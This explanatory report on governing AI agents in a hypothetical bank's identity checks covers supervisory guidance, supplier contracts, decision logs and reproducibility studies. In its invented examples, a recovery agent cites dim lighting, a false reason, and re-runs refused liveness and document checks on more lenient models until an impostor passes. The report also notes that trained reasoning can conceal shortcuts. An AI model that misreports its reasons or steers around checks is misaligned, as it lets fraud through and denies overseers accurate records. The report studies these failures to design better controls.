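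The limits should also depend on how much harm a delay would do. A rise in third-attempt passes may mean impostors are already getting accounts, so the bank should accept more false alarms for that measure than for attempts per case. For the most serious measures, the first response could be automatic and easy to reverse, such as turning off retries after refusals while an engineer investigates.

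A bank that compares each week only with the previous one can miss a slow decline. If escalations start at 300 a day and fall by 3% a week, no single week looks unusual, but after half a year only about 136 cases a day reach a reviewer. The bank should keep the values from validation as a fixed reference, and someone outside the team that runs the pipeline should approve any change to them.

### Whether annual review is too slow

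Whether annual reviews can work for agents depends on what changes during the year. The invented bank makes more than 3.6 million decisions between reviews, but that volume alone does not make an annual schedule unworkable.

Annual review is least adequate for a system that learns in use. Suppose the selector adjusts itself after every application to favor the models that let more people finish. Most impostors look like satisfied customers for months, so the selector learns to choose the lenient model more often, and within weeks it may behave very differently from the version the validators tested. A language model can learn without any change to the model itself if it keeps notes on past cases and consults them later. No review schedule is fast enough to catch these changes, so the bank should either turn this kind of learning off or collect the proposed changes and test each batch before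 it goes live.

Other agents stay the same until somebody edits a prompt or replaces a model. The 2011 guidance calls for validation of material changes whenever they occur. A bank that followed it while changing its configuration every week would test each material change, whereas an annual review alone would examine one version out of 52. This approach could still miss gradual change, because ten edits that each seem too small to be material may together produce a very different agent. The bank could require a full validation after a set number of small changes, or as soon as the stored test cases give noticeably different results.

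An unchanged system can also fail when its inputs change. Suppose a new deepfake tool appears in February and raises the liveness classifier's false acceptance rate from 1% to 5%. Even if the classifier is identical to the one the validators approved in January, four more impostors a day will get past the check, or more than 1,300 by the following January. More frequent full validations would help somewhat, but audits and daily measures would probably reveal the problem sooner and at less cost.

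Annual review is thus too slow to be the only check on an agent, and the agencies described it as a minimum, alongside continuous monitoring. It remains useful for questions that daily figures can't answer, such as whether the bank is tracking the right things. Reviewers could check whether each fraud discovered during the year had set off an alarm. If police inquiries exposed 40 impostors and none had set off an alarm, the bank would need new measures, even if every existing measure had stayed within its limits all year.

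## Outside suppliers and the reconstruction of past decisions

Suppose police ask the invented bank how an impostor opened an account there a year ago. The bank has to work out which models checked him, what scores they gave, and why the agents allowed him another attempt. By then, its suppliers may have replaced several of those models. How much the bank can find out depends on what its contracts required of the suppliers and what it saved on the day of the decision.

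### What the agencies expect of bought-in models

The 2011 guidance, which the FDIC later adopted, applied the same principles to models a bank bought as to those it built itself. The agencies wanted suppliers to explain how they had developed and tested a product, and to say where using it might cause problems. They also expected suppliers to keep monitoring the product and share the results with their clients.

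The bank still had to validate its own use of the product. If the supplier kept the code secret, the bank could rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. It also had to find out what data the supplier had used, justify any customization, and compare the model's output with the bank's own outcomes. For example, a liveness model that is 99% accurate on studio-quality video may do much worse on applicants in dim hallways. The agencies also wanted banks to keep as much knowledge as possible in-house and to have contingency plans in case a model became unavailable or its supplier could no longer support it.

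In 2026 the Federal Reserve and OCC, joined by the FDIC, shortened the guidance's passage on purchased models. They acknowledge that suppliers may withhold code, data and methods, but they still call validation of these models important and allow outside parties to do it. They kept the bank's own monitoring and outcomes analysis but dropped the contingency plans and the list of what suppliers should provide. The passage applies to a purchased liveness classifier, but footnote 3 excludes a purchased language model.

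### Contracts with third parties

Separate guidance on third parties, issued jointly by the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC in June 2023, has no such exclusion (OCC, 2023). It covers any business arrangement between a bank and another organization, but it doesn't have the force of law either. The agencies say a bank is as responsible for work it outsources as for work it does itself. If a supplier's agent lets impostors through, the bank is still responsible for its identification program.

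The agencies suggest contract terms that give the bank access to information, the right to audit the supplier, and notice of significant changes to the supplier's operations, such as mergers, new subcontractors and the departure of key staff. A bank that uses agents should add model updates to that list, and could ask for 60 days' notice, with access to the old and new versions during that period. The agencies also mention escrow agreements, which give a bank access to a supplier's source code under certain conditions, such as the supplier's insolvency. A bank could ask for the same access to retired model versions.

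The supplier that sells the invented bank its recovery agent may rent the underlying language model from a subcontractor with which the bank has no contract. The agencies suggest that a bank's contract with its supplier specify when the supplier must report its use of a subcontractor and whether it needs the bank's consent.

The agencies cut contingency planning from the model guidance, but the third-party guidance still covers plans for moving the work to another supplier or in-house. Contracts often require a supplier to return or destroy the bank's data when the relationship ends. If the supplier has the only copy of the agents' logs, the bank must collect them before then to be able to reconstruct old decisions.

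### Where a hosted language model causes trouble

A hosted language model runs on its supplier's servers. The bank sends it text and gets text back. Even if the supplier shared its training data, the bank would learn little, because most of the data would have nothing to do with identity checks. The 2023 guidance reasonably advises the bank to document what it could not find out, then add controls, look for other evidence or choose another supplier.

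Updates are harder to deal with because when the supplier retires a version, the bank has to switch by a date it did not choose, even if its validators have not finished testing the replacement. A large bank may be able to negotiate a later date. The agencies recognize that some banks have little negotiating power and note that banks may gain an advantage by negotiating as a group.

However, group negotiation could steer even more banks to the same supplier. Mortgage lending shows how concentrated a market for automated decision systems can become. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) analyzed 24.4 million mortgage applications from six large states between 2019 and 2023. Two systems, run by the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, handled between 77.7% and 90.0% of automated evaluations each year. Of the 2,376 lenders that used automated systems, 35.9% sent more than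 99% of their decisions through a single system. These figures don't show that any lender lost the ability to check its past decisions, but if a supplier with that much of the market retired a model without preserving it, many banks could lose that ability on the same day.

### The records a bank must keep

The identification rule, in the current text on eCFR, sets two retention periods.

| Record | Minimum retention |
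|---|---|
| Name, date of birth, address and identification number | Five years after the account closes (or, for a credit card account, closes or becomes dormant) |
| Description of each document the bank relied on: its type, number and place of issue, and any dates of issue and expiration | Five years after the bank makes the record |
| Description of the other methods the bank used to verify identity, and their results | Five years after the bank makes the record |
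| Description of how the bank resolved any substantive discrepancy | Five years after the bank makes the record |

If a customer keeps her account for 20 years, the bank must keep her name and date of birth for 25 years. It may discard its explanation of a conflicting address after five years. If someone discovers in the sixth year that she is an impostor, the bank may no longer have that explanation.

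The rule requires a description of the license, so the bank does not have to keep a copy. It does not mention model versions, scores or the number of attempts. But if an applicant failed the liveness check twice before passing, a bank that writes "liveness check passed" has arguably not described the results of its checks.

The rule also sets no clear retention period for records of refused applicants, because the first period starts when an account closes and these applicants never had one. A bank that wants to recognize returning fraudsters has to decide how long to keep those records, within the limits of privacy law.

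### A log of one decision

Ordinary software logs may not be enough to reconstruct a decision. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe KYC agents they deployed for a consumer credit product. They report that the agents resolved about four in five cases on the same day, compared with several days for manual processing. Internal auditors wanted to reconstruct each outcome from a single case number. The system logged the agents' use of tools, but nobody could trace those entries to particular cases.

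The agents had also consulted an outdated policy, which led them to demand extra verification from customers who no longer needed it. A log that records only "policy checked" would not reveal this mistake, so the bank needs to record which version the agent read. Guda and colleagues concluded that messages between agents should be the main unit of evidence, because a record of each model's output does not show how one agent's work influenced the next.

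Kubam's agents exchange messages over a shared event bus, so the invented bank could save every message there under the applicant's case number. The invented log below is for an application that arrived before the bank introduced its dispatcher and permitted routes. The agents gave the applicant three liveness attempts on one video and rerouted it twice.

| Time | Component and version | What it received | What it returned |
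|---|---|---|---|
| 19:02:10.1 | Image-quality service 3.2 | Video A | Grade: clear |
| 19:02:10.4 | Model selector, prompt 14 | Clear video; 212 people waiting; no models tried | Use the fast model |
| 19:02:10.9 | Fast liveness model 4 | Video A | Score 61, threshold 80: fail |
| 19:02:11.5 | Recovery agent, prompt 9 | Score 61; case description | Retry: "video probably too dim" |
| 19:02:11.8 | Model selector, prompt 14 | Clear video; fast model tried | Use the accurate model |
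| 19:02:12.9 | Accurate liveness model 2 | Video A | Score 55, threshold 80: fail |
| 19:02:13.5 | Recovery agent, prompt 9 | Score 55; case description | Retry: "video probably too dim" |
| 19:02:13.8 | Model selector, prompt 14 | Clear video; fast and accurate models tried | Use the model for poor light |
| 19:02:14.6 | Poor-light liveness model 3 | Video A | Score 82, threshold 80: pass |
| 19:02:15.1 | Escalation agent, prompt 6 | Final liveness score 82; no database conflicts | No review needed |
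| 19:02:15.3 | Risk engine 7 | Final liveness score; document, face match and database results | Open the account |

An investigator can see two problems here. The recovery agent gave lighting as the cause, although the image-quality service had graded the video as clear. The escalation agent received only the final score, with no record of the two failures. If the bank had saved only the last result of each check, the file would show an ordinary pass with a score of 82.

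The table is a summary, and the bank would need to save much more, including the video, the pictures of the license, the full text of every prompt and reply, any notes the agents kept from earlier steps, the exact version of the language model, and the thresholds and routing rules in force that evening. The bank should keep database results as the agents received them, because a credit bureau may correct an address the following week and a new query would then return a different result.

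People who run the pipeline may want to alter a log that embarrasses them. A hash-chained log makes this harder. For each entry, software uses a secret key to compute a code from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code. Anyone who alters an entry without the key breaks the chain from that point on. Someone outside the team that runs the agents should hold the key, since a person who has it could rewrite the whole chain. Even then, the method can only detect changes made after an entry was written and can't show that the entry was true to begin with. *KYA* (2026) follows one application through a log of this kind at an example bank with four loan agents.

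### The verifiability gap

A good log shows what happened, but an auditor may also want to know whether the agents would make the same decision again, or whether a different surname would have changed it. Answering those questions requires rerunning the system.

Han calls the shortfall between the evidence a decision requires and the evidence that remains the "verifiability gap". In simplified notation,

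G = max(0, R − V)

where R is the amount of verification the decision requires and V is the amount the bank can still provide when the auditor arrives. R grows with the agent's authority and the strictness of the audit. V depends on whether the bank can explain the decision and reproduce it. If V is at least as large as R, the gap is zero.

Suppose the selector at first only suggests a liveness model and an employee chooses. The bank then removes the employee from this step to save time. R rises because the selector now decides by itself, while V stays the same, so a gap may open without any change to the software. To close it, the bank can reduce the agent's authority, keep better records of how each decision came about, or preserve the models so it can rerun them.

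The bank can keep better records on its own, but it needs the supplier's cooperation to preserve a hosted model, so Han considers reproducibility the more vulnerable of the two. Han also expects the ability to reproduce decisions to drop abruptly at updates rather than decline steadily, which is a reason to reopen an agent's approval after each material update. Han doesn't calculate G for any actual decision, so the formula is more useful for organizing these choices than for measuring anything.

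### Old decisions and new versions

In the first of four studies, Han tested what happens when a supplier releases new versions of a model. The test set had 32 constructed cases, eight each on credit, trading, money laundering and portfolio rebalancing. Han ran each case three times, with the same instructions, on each of four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus spanning 185 days. Han took the first release's most common answer to each case as the original decision.

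The second release recovered all 32 original decisions, a score of 1.000. The score then fell to 0.906, or 29 of 32. Every changed decision became more cautious, for example from "buy" to "hold". The third and fourth releases changed decisions in different cases, so a bank could not have predicted the fourth release's changes from the third's.

The newer decisions may have been better, but an auditor wants to know what the bank's system did at the time, and a better model can't show that. The study compared releases that Anthropic had openly dated, so it is not evidence that suppliers change models secretly.

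Suppliers can also withdraw the settings that make reruns possible. One is temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Claude Opus 5 rejected Han's requests to set it to zero. Anthropic had never let customers set the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. In a forum thread titled *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, a customer complains that Google removed similar settings from Gemini 3.6. This is weak evidence that the problem isn't confined to one supplier.

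These settings greatly affected Llama 3.2, a small model with three billion parameters that Han ran locally. With the temperature at zero, it answered each case the same way every time. When Han left both settings unspecified, an average of 83% of a single agent's answers matched its most common answer to the same case. For a chain of ten agents, the average was 74%.

Controlling the settings of a hosted model didn't guarantee identical results. A dated release of Claude Haiku, with the temperature at zero, departed from its usual answer in 1 of 320 runs. Claude Opus 5, on its default settings, did so in 1 of 960, when it referred a clear credit approval for review because of a single late payment. Han treats these as counterexamples rather than estimates of a rate, but they are enough to show that a bank can't promise an auditor that a rerun will give the same result.

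An ordinary statistical model can cause the same problem. In the third study, Han trained a simple credit model on 5,808 real applications, then retrained it on 7,745. The method, the five input variables and the thresholds stayed the same. On 1,937 other applications, the two versions ranked borrowers almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.7901 and 0.7899, but 23 applicants got a different decision. One applicant's risk score fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, below the threshold of 0.55, which changed a denial to a referral. Each version repeated its own result for that applicant in ten out of ten runs.

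All 23 applicants' scores had started within 0.0161 of a threshold. If an update to the invented bank's fast liveness model changed results at the same rate, about 119 of a day's 10,000 applications would get a different result. A liveness model that scores most videos far from its threshold would presumably change fewer. The bank would still need the old version to investigate those cases, because the new version would not reproduce the decision the applicant received.

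### Consistent agents that stop telling cases apart

Han's other two studies show why consistency alone is a poor test for a bank to use when choosing agents.

In the second study, Han arranged the small Llama model either as one agent or as a chain of ten. In the chain, only the first few agents saw the case, later ones worked from other agents' reports, and the last one decided. With the temperature at zero, each arrangement made the same decisions every time it was run, but the two arrangements agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. A bank that rearranges its agents may therefore be changing its policy without editing any rule.

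Han then let the temperature vary and increased the number of agents from 1 to 50. Consistency fell from 91% with one agent to 75% with five, then recovered to 88% with forty. The recovery was misleading because it came partly from the system no longer distinguishing between cases. At forty agents, it escalated all eight money-laundering cases, including some it had cleared with fewer agents. The agents' written reports never matched exactly from one run to the next in these 1,120 runs.

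The fourth study used 32 real credit applications, of which the original credit model from the third study had denied 12, referred 10 and approved 10. With fifty agents, the small model denied 30 of the 32, while a larger Llama model with eight billion parameters referred 30. A single agent on the small model, with the temperature at zero, approved all 32 applicants. It reproduced every decision and every word of its reasoning, so it would have scored perfectly in an audit that measured only reproducibility.

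Han attributes the loss of distinctions to the way the agents are arranged. The fourth study supports this only in part, because the small model approved everyone even when it worked alone, although it made all three kinds of decision with two agents. The model's weakness and the arrangement probably both matter. Adding agents also lengthened the text that passed between them, so the experiments can't separate the effect of a longer chain from the effect of longer text.

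There are other reasons not to apply these numbers directly to a bank. The agent studies used only 32 cases at a time, and most of the runs used models far weaker than a bank would choose. Han also tested a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, with 1, 10 and 40 agents, and it too distinguished less between cases at 40. But the measure was unstable. For the larger Llama model, the value at 40 agents nearly doubled when Han recalculated it from three runs per case instead of five. Han did not measure how well anyone could explain the decisions, and none of the cases was an identity check.

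The invented bank has only five agents, and most of its evidence comes from specialized models, so a collapse like the one at forty agents seems unlikely. The comparison of one agent with ten is more relevant, because banks often rearrange agents. Before the bank relies on a consistency score, it should test the agents on cases with different correct answers, because a recovery agent that always orders a retry would score perfectly even when a retry is wrong.

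### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a bank can save this text as a record of why an agent acted. Han warns, however, that a plausible explanation may not reflect how the system reached its decision. In Han's theory, a bank's ability to explain a decision is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is how much of the decision process the bank's records cover, and the second is how faithfully they reflect what caused the decision. If the bank saves everything but the agent's written reasoning has no connection with why it acted, the product is 1 × 0 = 0, and saving more text of the same kind would not raise it.

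A bank that saves an agent's reasoning has a reliable record of what the agent wrote, but not necessarily of why it acted. Reasoning that shows no sign of a problem is especially weak evidence if someone has trained the model to produce it, because a model penalized for mentioning a shortcut could learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it. The bank can't see how its supplier trained a hosted model, so it should ask whether the supplier penalizes or rewards the content of the reasoning.

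The bank's own staff could create a similar problem. If engineers keep rewriting the recovery agent's prompt until its reasoning no longer contains phrases such as "give the applicant another chance", the agent may still order just as many retries but describe them in milder terms. The bank can avoid this by judging prompts on the agent's decisions.

Written reasoning is still worth saving because investigators can test it. In the sample log, the recovery agent cited dim lighting, but the image grade contradicts this. The bank could also rerun the case with the video described as bright. If the agent still orders a retry in 95 of 100 runs, lighting was probably not the reason. Han ran a similar test on the original credit model, changing one factor at a time in the denied application. Each of three changes turned the denial into a referral, consistent with the stated reasons. This test requires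 the version that made the decision, so a bank that loses the old model also loses its best way to check that model's explanations.

### What to preserve, and at what cost

Han recommends keeping an "executable evidence bundle", which contains the model, the data its tools returned, the settings, the messages between agents and the thresholds. A bank can't get all of this from every supplier, and some parts cost far more than others.

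| Option | What it allows later | Main costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored evidence | Staff can see what each component received and returned | Storage, and security for a large collection of faces and licenses | It can't show what the agents would have done in a different case |
| Fixed version of a hosted model | The bank can rerun decisions until the supplier retires the version | Delayed improvements, and new tests at each retirement | The supplier sets the end date, and results may still vary |
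| Self-hosted model | The bank can rerun decisions for as long as it keeps the model and its software | Computers, engineers and perhaps a less capable model | Old software may become insecure or stop working on new machines |

Storing text costs very little. If the agents' prompts, replies and scores take up 50 kilobytes per application, the invented bank accumulates about 0.9 terabytes in five years. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing it all would then cost about $18 a month. If videos and pictures take up 20 megabytes per application, five years' worth takes up 365 terabytes and costs about $7,300 a month. That cost is still modest for a bank, but a thief who copied the collection would have images of the faces and licenses of millions of people. The bank could keep the pictures for a shorter time than the text, or keep them only for cases with a retry or a discrepancy.

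Staying on a fixed, dated version is easy until the supplier retires it. The bank should run a few thousand past cases through the old and new versions while it still has both, and save the results. It could then tell an auditor how often the two disagreed and on what kinds of cases, even after the old one is gone.

Self-hosting gives the bank the most control. Han's local model returned its usual answer in all 320 runs with the temperature at zero, although a larger local model did not always give the same output when ten agents worked in a chain. The bank would need at least two machines in case one fails, and engineers to maintain them. It would pay for the machines around the clock, even when few people apply. This expense is hard to justify for an agent that drafts notes for reviewers, but makes more sense for one that can give a refused applicant another attempt.

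One can reasonably object to spending much on reruns, because a bank could never rerun a human employee's decision either, and examiners accepted a good file. The identification rule also requires descriptions, not working copies of old software. For a single disputed account, the stored evidence will usually be enough. Reruns become more valuable when the bank suspects a pattern, because it can use them to test whether surnames affected the decisions or to count how many other applicants got the same unjustified retry.

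The invented bank should probably start by saving complete text logs for every application, since they cost almost nothing. If a fixed rule can replace the selector, the bank also gains a few lines of code that are easy to keep and rerun. If the bank still wants a hosted language model as its recovery agent, it can let the agent recommend retries after refusals but not order them.

The bank should also practice rebuilding decisions before the police or anyone else asks it to. Every quarter, internal auditors could pick 20 applications from a year earlier and try to reconstruct each one from its case number. If they can't determine which model version produced a score, the bank can start recording the version that week.

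## Proposals for adapting or replacing the model risk approach

Suppose the invented bank's auditors reconstruct an account opening from before the bank introduced permitted routes and find a forged driver's license. The slower document model had rejected the license, but the recovery agent attributed the rejection to glare and ordered another attempt. Because the queue was long, the selector sent the same picture to the quick model, which compares only the layout. The layout was perfect, so the quick model passed the license, and the escalation agent therefore did not refer the case to anyone.

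Suppose the slower model passes 5% of forgeries, the faster model passes 40%, and their errors are independent. If the agents retry every forgery the slower model refuses on the faster one, 43% get through (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.40). If they retry only one in five, 12.6% get through, about two and a half times the slower model's rate.

Bankers, consultants and suppliers disagree about how to prevent such a case. Some would revise the 2011 model risk approach, while others would govern agents as software, as a source of operational losses or as holders of delegated authority. US supervisors left the choice to banks when they excluded agentic AI from their guidance in April 2026. Several supervisors abroad have kept agents in scope.

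### Revising the 2011 approach

In *SR 11-7 in the Age of Agentic AI*, Sharma (2026) argued for revising the guidance seven weeks before the agencies replaced it. Sharma, who leads model risk work at Citigroup, considers governance, independent validation and effective challenge still sound. However, the 2011 text assumes that models stay the same between reviews, whereas an agent's behavior may change without anyone redeveloping it. Sharma would therefore supplement periodic validation with continuous monitoring and controls on use.

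Controls on use would help more than monitoring in the case of the forged license. The agents may have been retrying refused documents on the quick model since launch, in which case a monitor that looks for changes would find none. Monitoring would catch the retries only if the bank had decided in advance to count documents that pass after a refusal.

Sharma also worries that many banks depend on the same few AI suppliers, which makes each bank's own controls less effective. A single bank cannot see a weakness it shares with others, so this part of the proposal depends on supervisors comparing banks.

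The third change Sharma wants is clearer expectations for explanations. The 2011 guidance never specified how much explanation is enough for effective challenge of a complex model, and Sharma does not propose a standard. One possible standard is that a validator who reads an agent's explanations should be able to predict which refused documents the agent will retry. An explanation that cites glare would fail this standard if the agent also retried sharp pictures.

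Sharma warned that abandoning SR 11-7 could create a "regulatory vacuum". Sharma also took for granted that the guidance covered agents, which the agencies soon contradicted. The proposals would keep agents within the remit of model risk managers, Sharma's own profession, but that doesn't weaken the case for measuring how agents affect error rates.

IBM, writing as a supplier, reaches a similar conclusion in *Governing Agentic AI in Financial Institutions*. It argues that banks do not need a new kind of governance for agents and can combine the risk tiers, validation, monitoring and change procedures of their existing model risk programs with operational risk management. Model risk staff would define how far an agent may depart from expected behavior, and operational risk staff would handle incidents and check that agents stay within those limits in daily use.

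IBM's paper divides responsibility among the usual "three lines of defense": the business unit that runs the agents and owns their risks, the risk staff who set standards and challenge the unit, and the internal auditors who check both. Its summary of US rules is out of date because it still lists SR 11-7 as the US standard, but a bank can adopt the arrangement voluntarily.

IBM considers human checkpoints mandatory for agents in its two highest risk tiers. If the invented bank interpreted this as requiring a person to review every decision, its 10,000 daily applications would take 1,000 hours to review at six minutes each. It could instead require a person's approval whenever a document passes after a refusal. Reviewing 100 such cases a day would take 10 hours, and a reviewer would have seen the forged license.

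IBM Promontory, IBM's financial regulation consulting arm, is more critical of existing programs but recommends compatible controls. One is "contribution analysis", in which developers check whether each agent improves the result enough to justify its risk. The invented bank could replay 1,000 refused documents, half of them forged, with and without the recovery agent. Promontory also recommends that developers deliberately slow down or break services before launch. A test with an artificially long queue might have shown the selector switching to the quick model.

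IBM's proposed alert for excessive retries would probably have missed the forgery, because the agents retried only once. An alert has to respond to the order of results as well as the number of attempts. IBM sells both AI agents and advice on governing them, so it has a commercial reason to say that banks can safely expand their use of agents by extending existing programs.

### Software, operational risk and delegated authority

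Sharma describes a recurring debate over whether banks should govern advanced AI as software or as models. The practical argument for software is that a bank's engineers already control versions, permissions and releases, and can apply these controls to a fixed retry rule as easily as to a language model. In an afternoon, an engineer could write a test to block any release that could send a refused document to a weaker model.

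Sharma objects that treating AI only as technology understates the danger of bias, unstable behavior and decisions that nobody can question. The forged license case partly supports this objection, because nothing crashed and every agent took an action its designers had allowed. The engineer's test would have worked, but only if someone had already done the validators' work of measuring both models on forgeries and had found the faster one weaker.

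Paul Merrison of Tetrate, a software infrastructure company, argues in *SR 11-7 Just Wrote Itself Out of the GenAI Conversation* (2026) that a system is easier to govern under any framework if it is transparent and gives the same output for the same input. FINOS, a foundation that promotes open-source software in finance, published the post. With such a system, auditors could reproduce the retry, but a forger could also count on it every time.

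Merrison's point about boundaries is more useful here, because the US guidance no longer defines the model for these systems and a bank has to define it in its supplier contracts, board reports and validation documents. The supplier can truthfully report that 5% of forgeries pass if the contract defines the model as the slower document classifier, but has to report 12.6% if the contract defines it as the whole document check, including retries.

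A bank could govern agents under its operational risk framework, which covers losses from failed processes, people, systems or outside events. It would then not need to decide whether an agent is a model, because a mistaken retry of an identity check is an operational failure whether a rule, a language model or a clerk ordered it. The framework also includes incident procedures, which agents may make more urgent. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) called for tighter controls and warned that autonomous AI introduces risks that can "materialise at great speed", according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

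But operational risk staff learn largely from losses, and an account opened with a forged license may cause none for a year, or none that the bank ever sees. A bank that expects to lose $300 on each such account might also decide that accepting a few a week costs less than slowing the queue, but the identification rule requires a reasonable belief that the bank knows each customer's true identity, regardless of expected losses.

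Delegated authority is the oldest of these ideas. A junior loan officer may approve loans up to a certain amount, and anything larger needs a senior colleague's signature. Ravi Menon, a former head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), asked why anyone would give an AI agent "looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager" (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). Menon was talking about clients' investments, but his argument applies well to identity verification. Few banks would let a clerk overturn a colleague's refusal by showing the license to someone less careful. On this view, the bank's mistake was letting an agent reopen a refusal at all.

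The analogy is weaker when an agent makes many decisions. A loan officer makes perhaps a few dozen a week, few enough for a manager to read. The selector makes at least 20,000 a day, and even if each is within its authority, together they may let in far more impostors. An agent also can't lose its job, so the bank has to set fixed limits where it could partly rely on an employee's caution.

Singapore has the most developed version of this approach. In July 2026, MAS and a group of financial firms published a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*, 2026). The proposed framework covers how a firm authorizes an agent's actions, when it brings in a person and what it records about consequential decisions. Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS did not commit to making the framework mandatory.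 *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS is also developing a protocol to help institutions establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate. The protocol appears to be for outside agents that approach a bank on a customer's behalf, so it would not govern the invented bank's selector.

### Freedom or lack of direction

Critics of the US exclusion do not want the old guidance restored unchanged. The American Banker opinion article that asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for every agent argues that the agencies were right to remove a framework that didn't fit, but took a risk by not replacing it. SR 11-7 gave each model an owner and a validator. When one agent's output becomes another's input, much as in the forged license case, errors spread, and the new guidance doesn't settle who is responsible for the result.

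Some of the article's evidence is weaker. It cites a finding by Galileo AI, which sells AI testing tools, that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours, but the invented bank's agents were not compromised and only made a poor choice. The article also cites the Government Accountability Office's conclusion that SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That conclusion did not make SR 11-7 binding on banks, because the act requires agencies to report rules to Congress and defines them broadly enough to include much guidance.

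The article is more persuasive on who pays for losses. Since January 2026, standard policy terms have allowed insurers to exclude generative AI from general liability coverage, and suppliers' contracts cap the suppliers' liability at 12 months of fees. If the hypothetical bank rents its recovery agent for $100,000 a year and loses $2 million through it, the bank may have to bear $1.9 million itself.

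Supporters of the exclusion emphasize that it removed uncertainty. In ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026), Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, says examiners often judged banks' AI under guidance that predated generative AI, and that this hurt banks' ability to innovate. He expects the change to help banks of all sizes, "particularly community banks". Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a law firm's blog, also expects the exclusion to end uncertainty and encourage innovation in models, but warns that examiners can still find a bank unsafe or unsound because of weak practices.

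SR 11-7 addressed the risk of using bad models. According to American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, the 2026 text also recognizes the risk of not using models. This matters for security because criminals keep attacking while a bank validates a tool. If five impostors got through each day, a six-week delay would let in 210. The article also calls full validation before launch "nearly impossible" for tools whose behavior changes afterward, and sees the exclusion as an honest response to that problem.

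This is a good argument for launching an agent that adds a check, but it gives little support for launching one that offers refused applicants another chance. The exclusion applies equally to both kinds of agent.

It is hard to tell how much the old guidance held banks back. In the KPMG survey that began 11 days after the exclusion, 39% of the banks had already deployed agents, most of them presumably while SR 11-7 was in force. The guidance didn't stop those banks, though it may have slowed them or discouraged smaller ones. Merrison points out that the exclusion also removed the single framework under which a bank could defend such a system. Fair lending, credit reporting, third-party and state rules still apply, each with its own authority.

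FINOS nevertheless presents the change as an opportunity, because banks and suppliers can influence what comes next when the agencies ask for information. Merrison expects the agencies to start from Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr's concern, raised in November 2025, that generative AI's decisions must be well controlled, precise, explainable and replicable. The people making these predictions have something to gain. The bankers' association represents the firms that examiners would otherwise question, FINOS is recruiting contributors to its own governance framework, and Tetrate's customers run the systems under discussion.

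The two sides probably differ most over the effect on small banks. Nichols thinks small banks benefit particularly. But a bank with three compliance officers may copy its supplier's controls for agents, whereas a large bank has validators who can design their own. A short official list of minimum controls, such as a ban on retrying refused documents on a weaker model, would restrict the small bank very little and save it a good deal of work.

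### Britain, Canada and Singapore

The UK's equivalent of SR 11-7 is SS1/23, which the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) put into effect in May 2024. In its May 2026 post, FINOS says SS1/23 still applies and is stronger than the US text for these systems. The PRA defines a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into output, which may be qualitative. A language model that only returns the word "retry" therefore probably counts as a model under SS1/23, whereas this is hard to determine under the US definition. The PRA also wants banks to consider applying parts of the approach to complex decision rules that aren't models.

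SS1/23 applies only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, so a small online bank could fall outside it. It sets expectations rather than rules, but a bank must make a senior manager responsible for its whole model risk framework.

Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has gone further with *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect on May 1, 2027, and covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including branches of foreign banks. Under the guideline, a model is any application of assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI, that "processes input data to generate results". The earlier version covered only quantitative estimates, according to the law firm Deeth Williams Wall. Some commenters asked OSFI to narrow the new definition, but Munipalle replied in the regulator's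 letter to institutions, *Guideline E-23*, that OSFI had left it "intentionally broad".

The definition of a model in OSFI's Guideline E-23 mentions "judgmental assumptions", so it may cover a fixed retry rule that an engineer based on experience. An institution can exempt models with negligible risk, but it has to approve and track the exemptions. OSFI counts a model's autonomy and its effects on customers toward its risk rating. The rating helps determine who must approve the model and what limits apply to its use, and the bank should review the rating after a material change in use. Sending refused documents to the quick model would arguably be such a change. IBM rates E-23 as strong on governance but limited on controls for individual agents, which seems fair for a guideline based on principles.

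The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has written guidelines for AI instead of extending a definition of models. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that MAS issued them on October 7, 2026, for all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Digital Policy Alert notes that they expressly include AI agents. Institutions should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems from October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle by October 2028. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

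A bank that used all the time available could therefore have a board-approved policy on agents a year before it has to show the testing and monitoring that would catch a bad retry. Because the guidelines apply only to AI tools, they probably don't cover a retry rule that doesn't use AI but does the same harm.

### One-to-one face checks in the EU

The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, distinguishes between finding out who someone is and confirming a claimed identity. It lists remote biometric identification as a high-risk use but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. A face match that compares one selfie with one license is therefore not subject to the Act's requirements on human oversight, logging and accuracy for high-risk systems.

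The EU AI Act's high-risk entry on creditworthiness exempts systems that detect financial fraud, and no entry covers a bank's check of a driver's license. IBM Promontory's claim that agents that assess fraud are clearly high-risk is therefore too broad.

The exclusion for face checks applies only when their "sole purpose" is to confirm a claimed identity. A bank that also searches the selfie against thousands of past applicants to find repeat fraudsters is doing more than that. It is less clear whether the search counts as remote identification, since the applicant filmed herself, and a bank with European customers should get legal advice before adding one.

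| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it covers | Would it cover the recovery agent? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, SS1/23 | In effect since May 2024 | Quantitative methods with any kind of output | Probably | Expectations for banks that use their own capital models |
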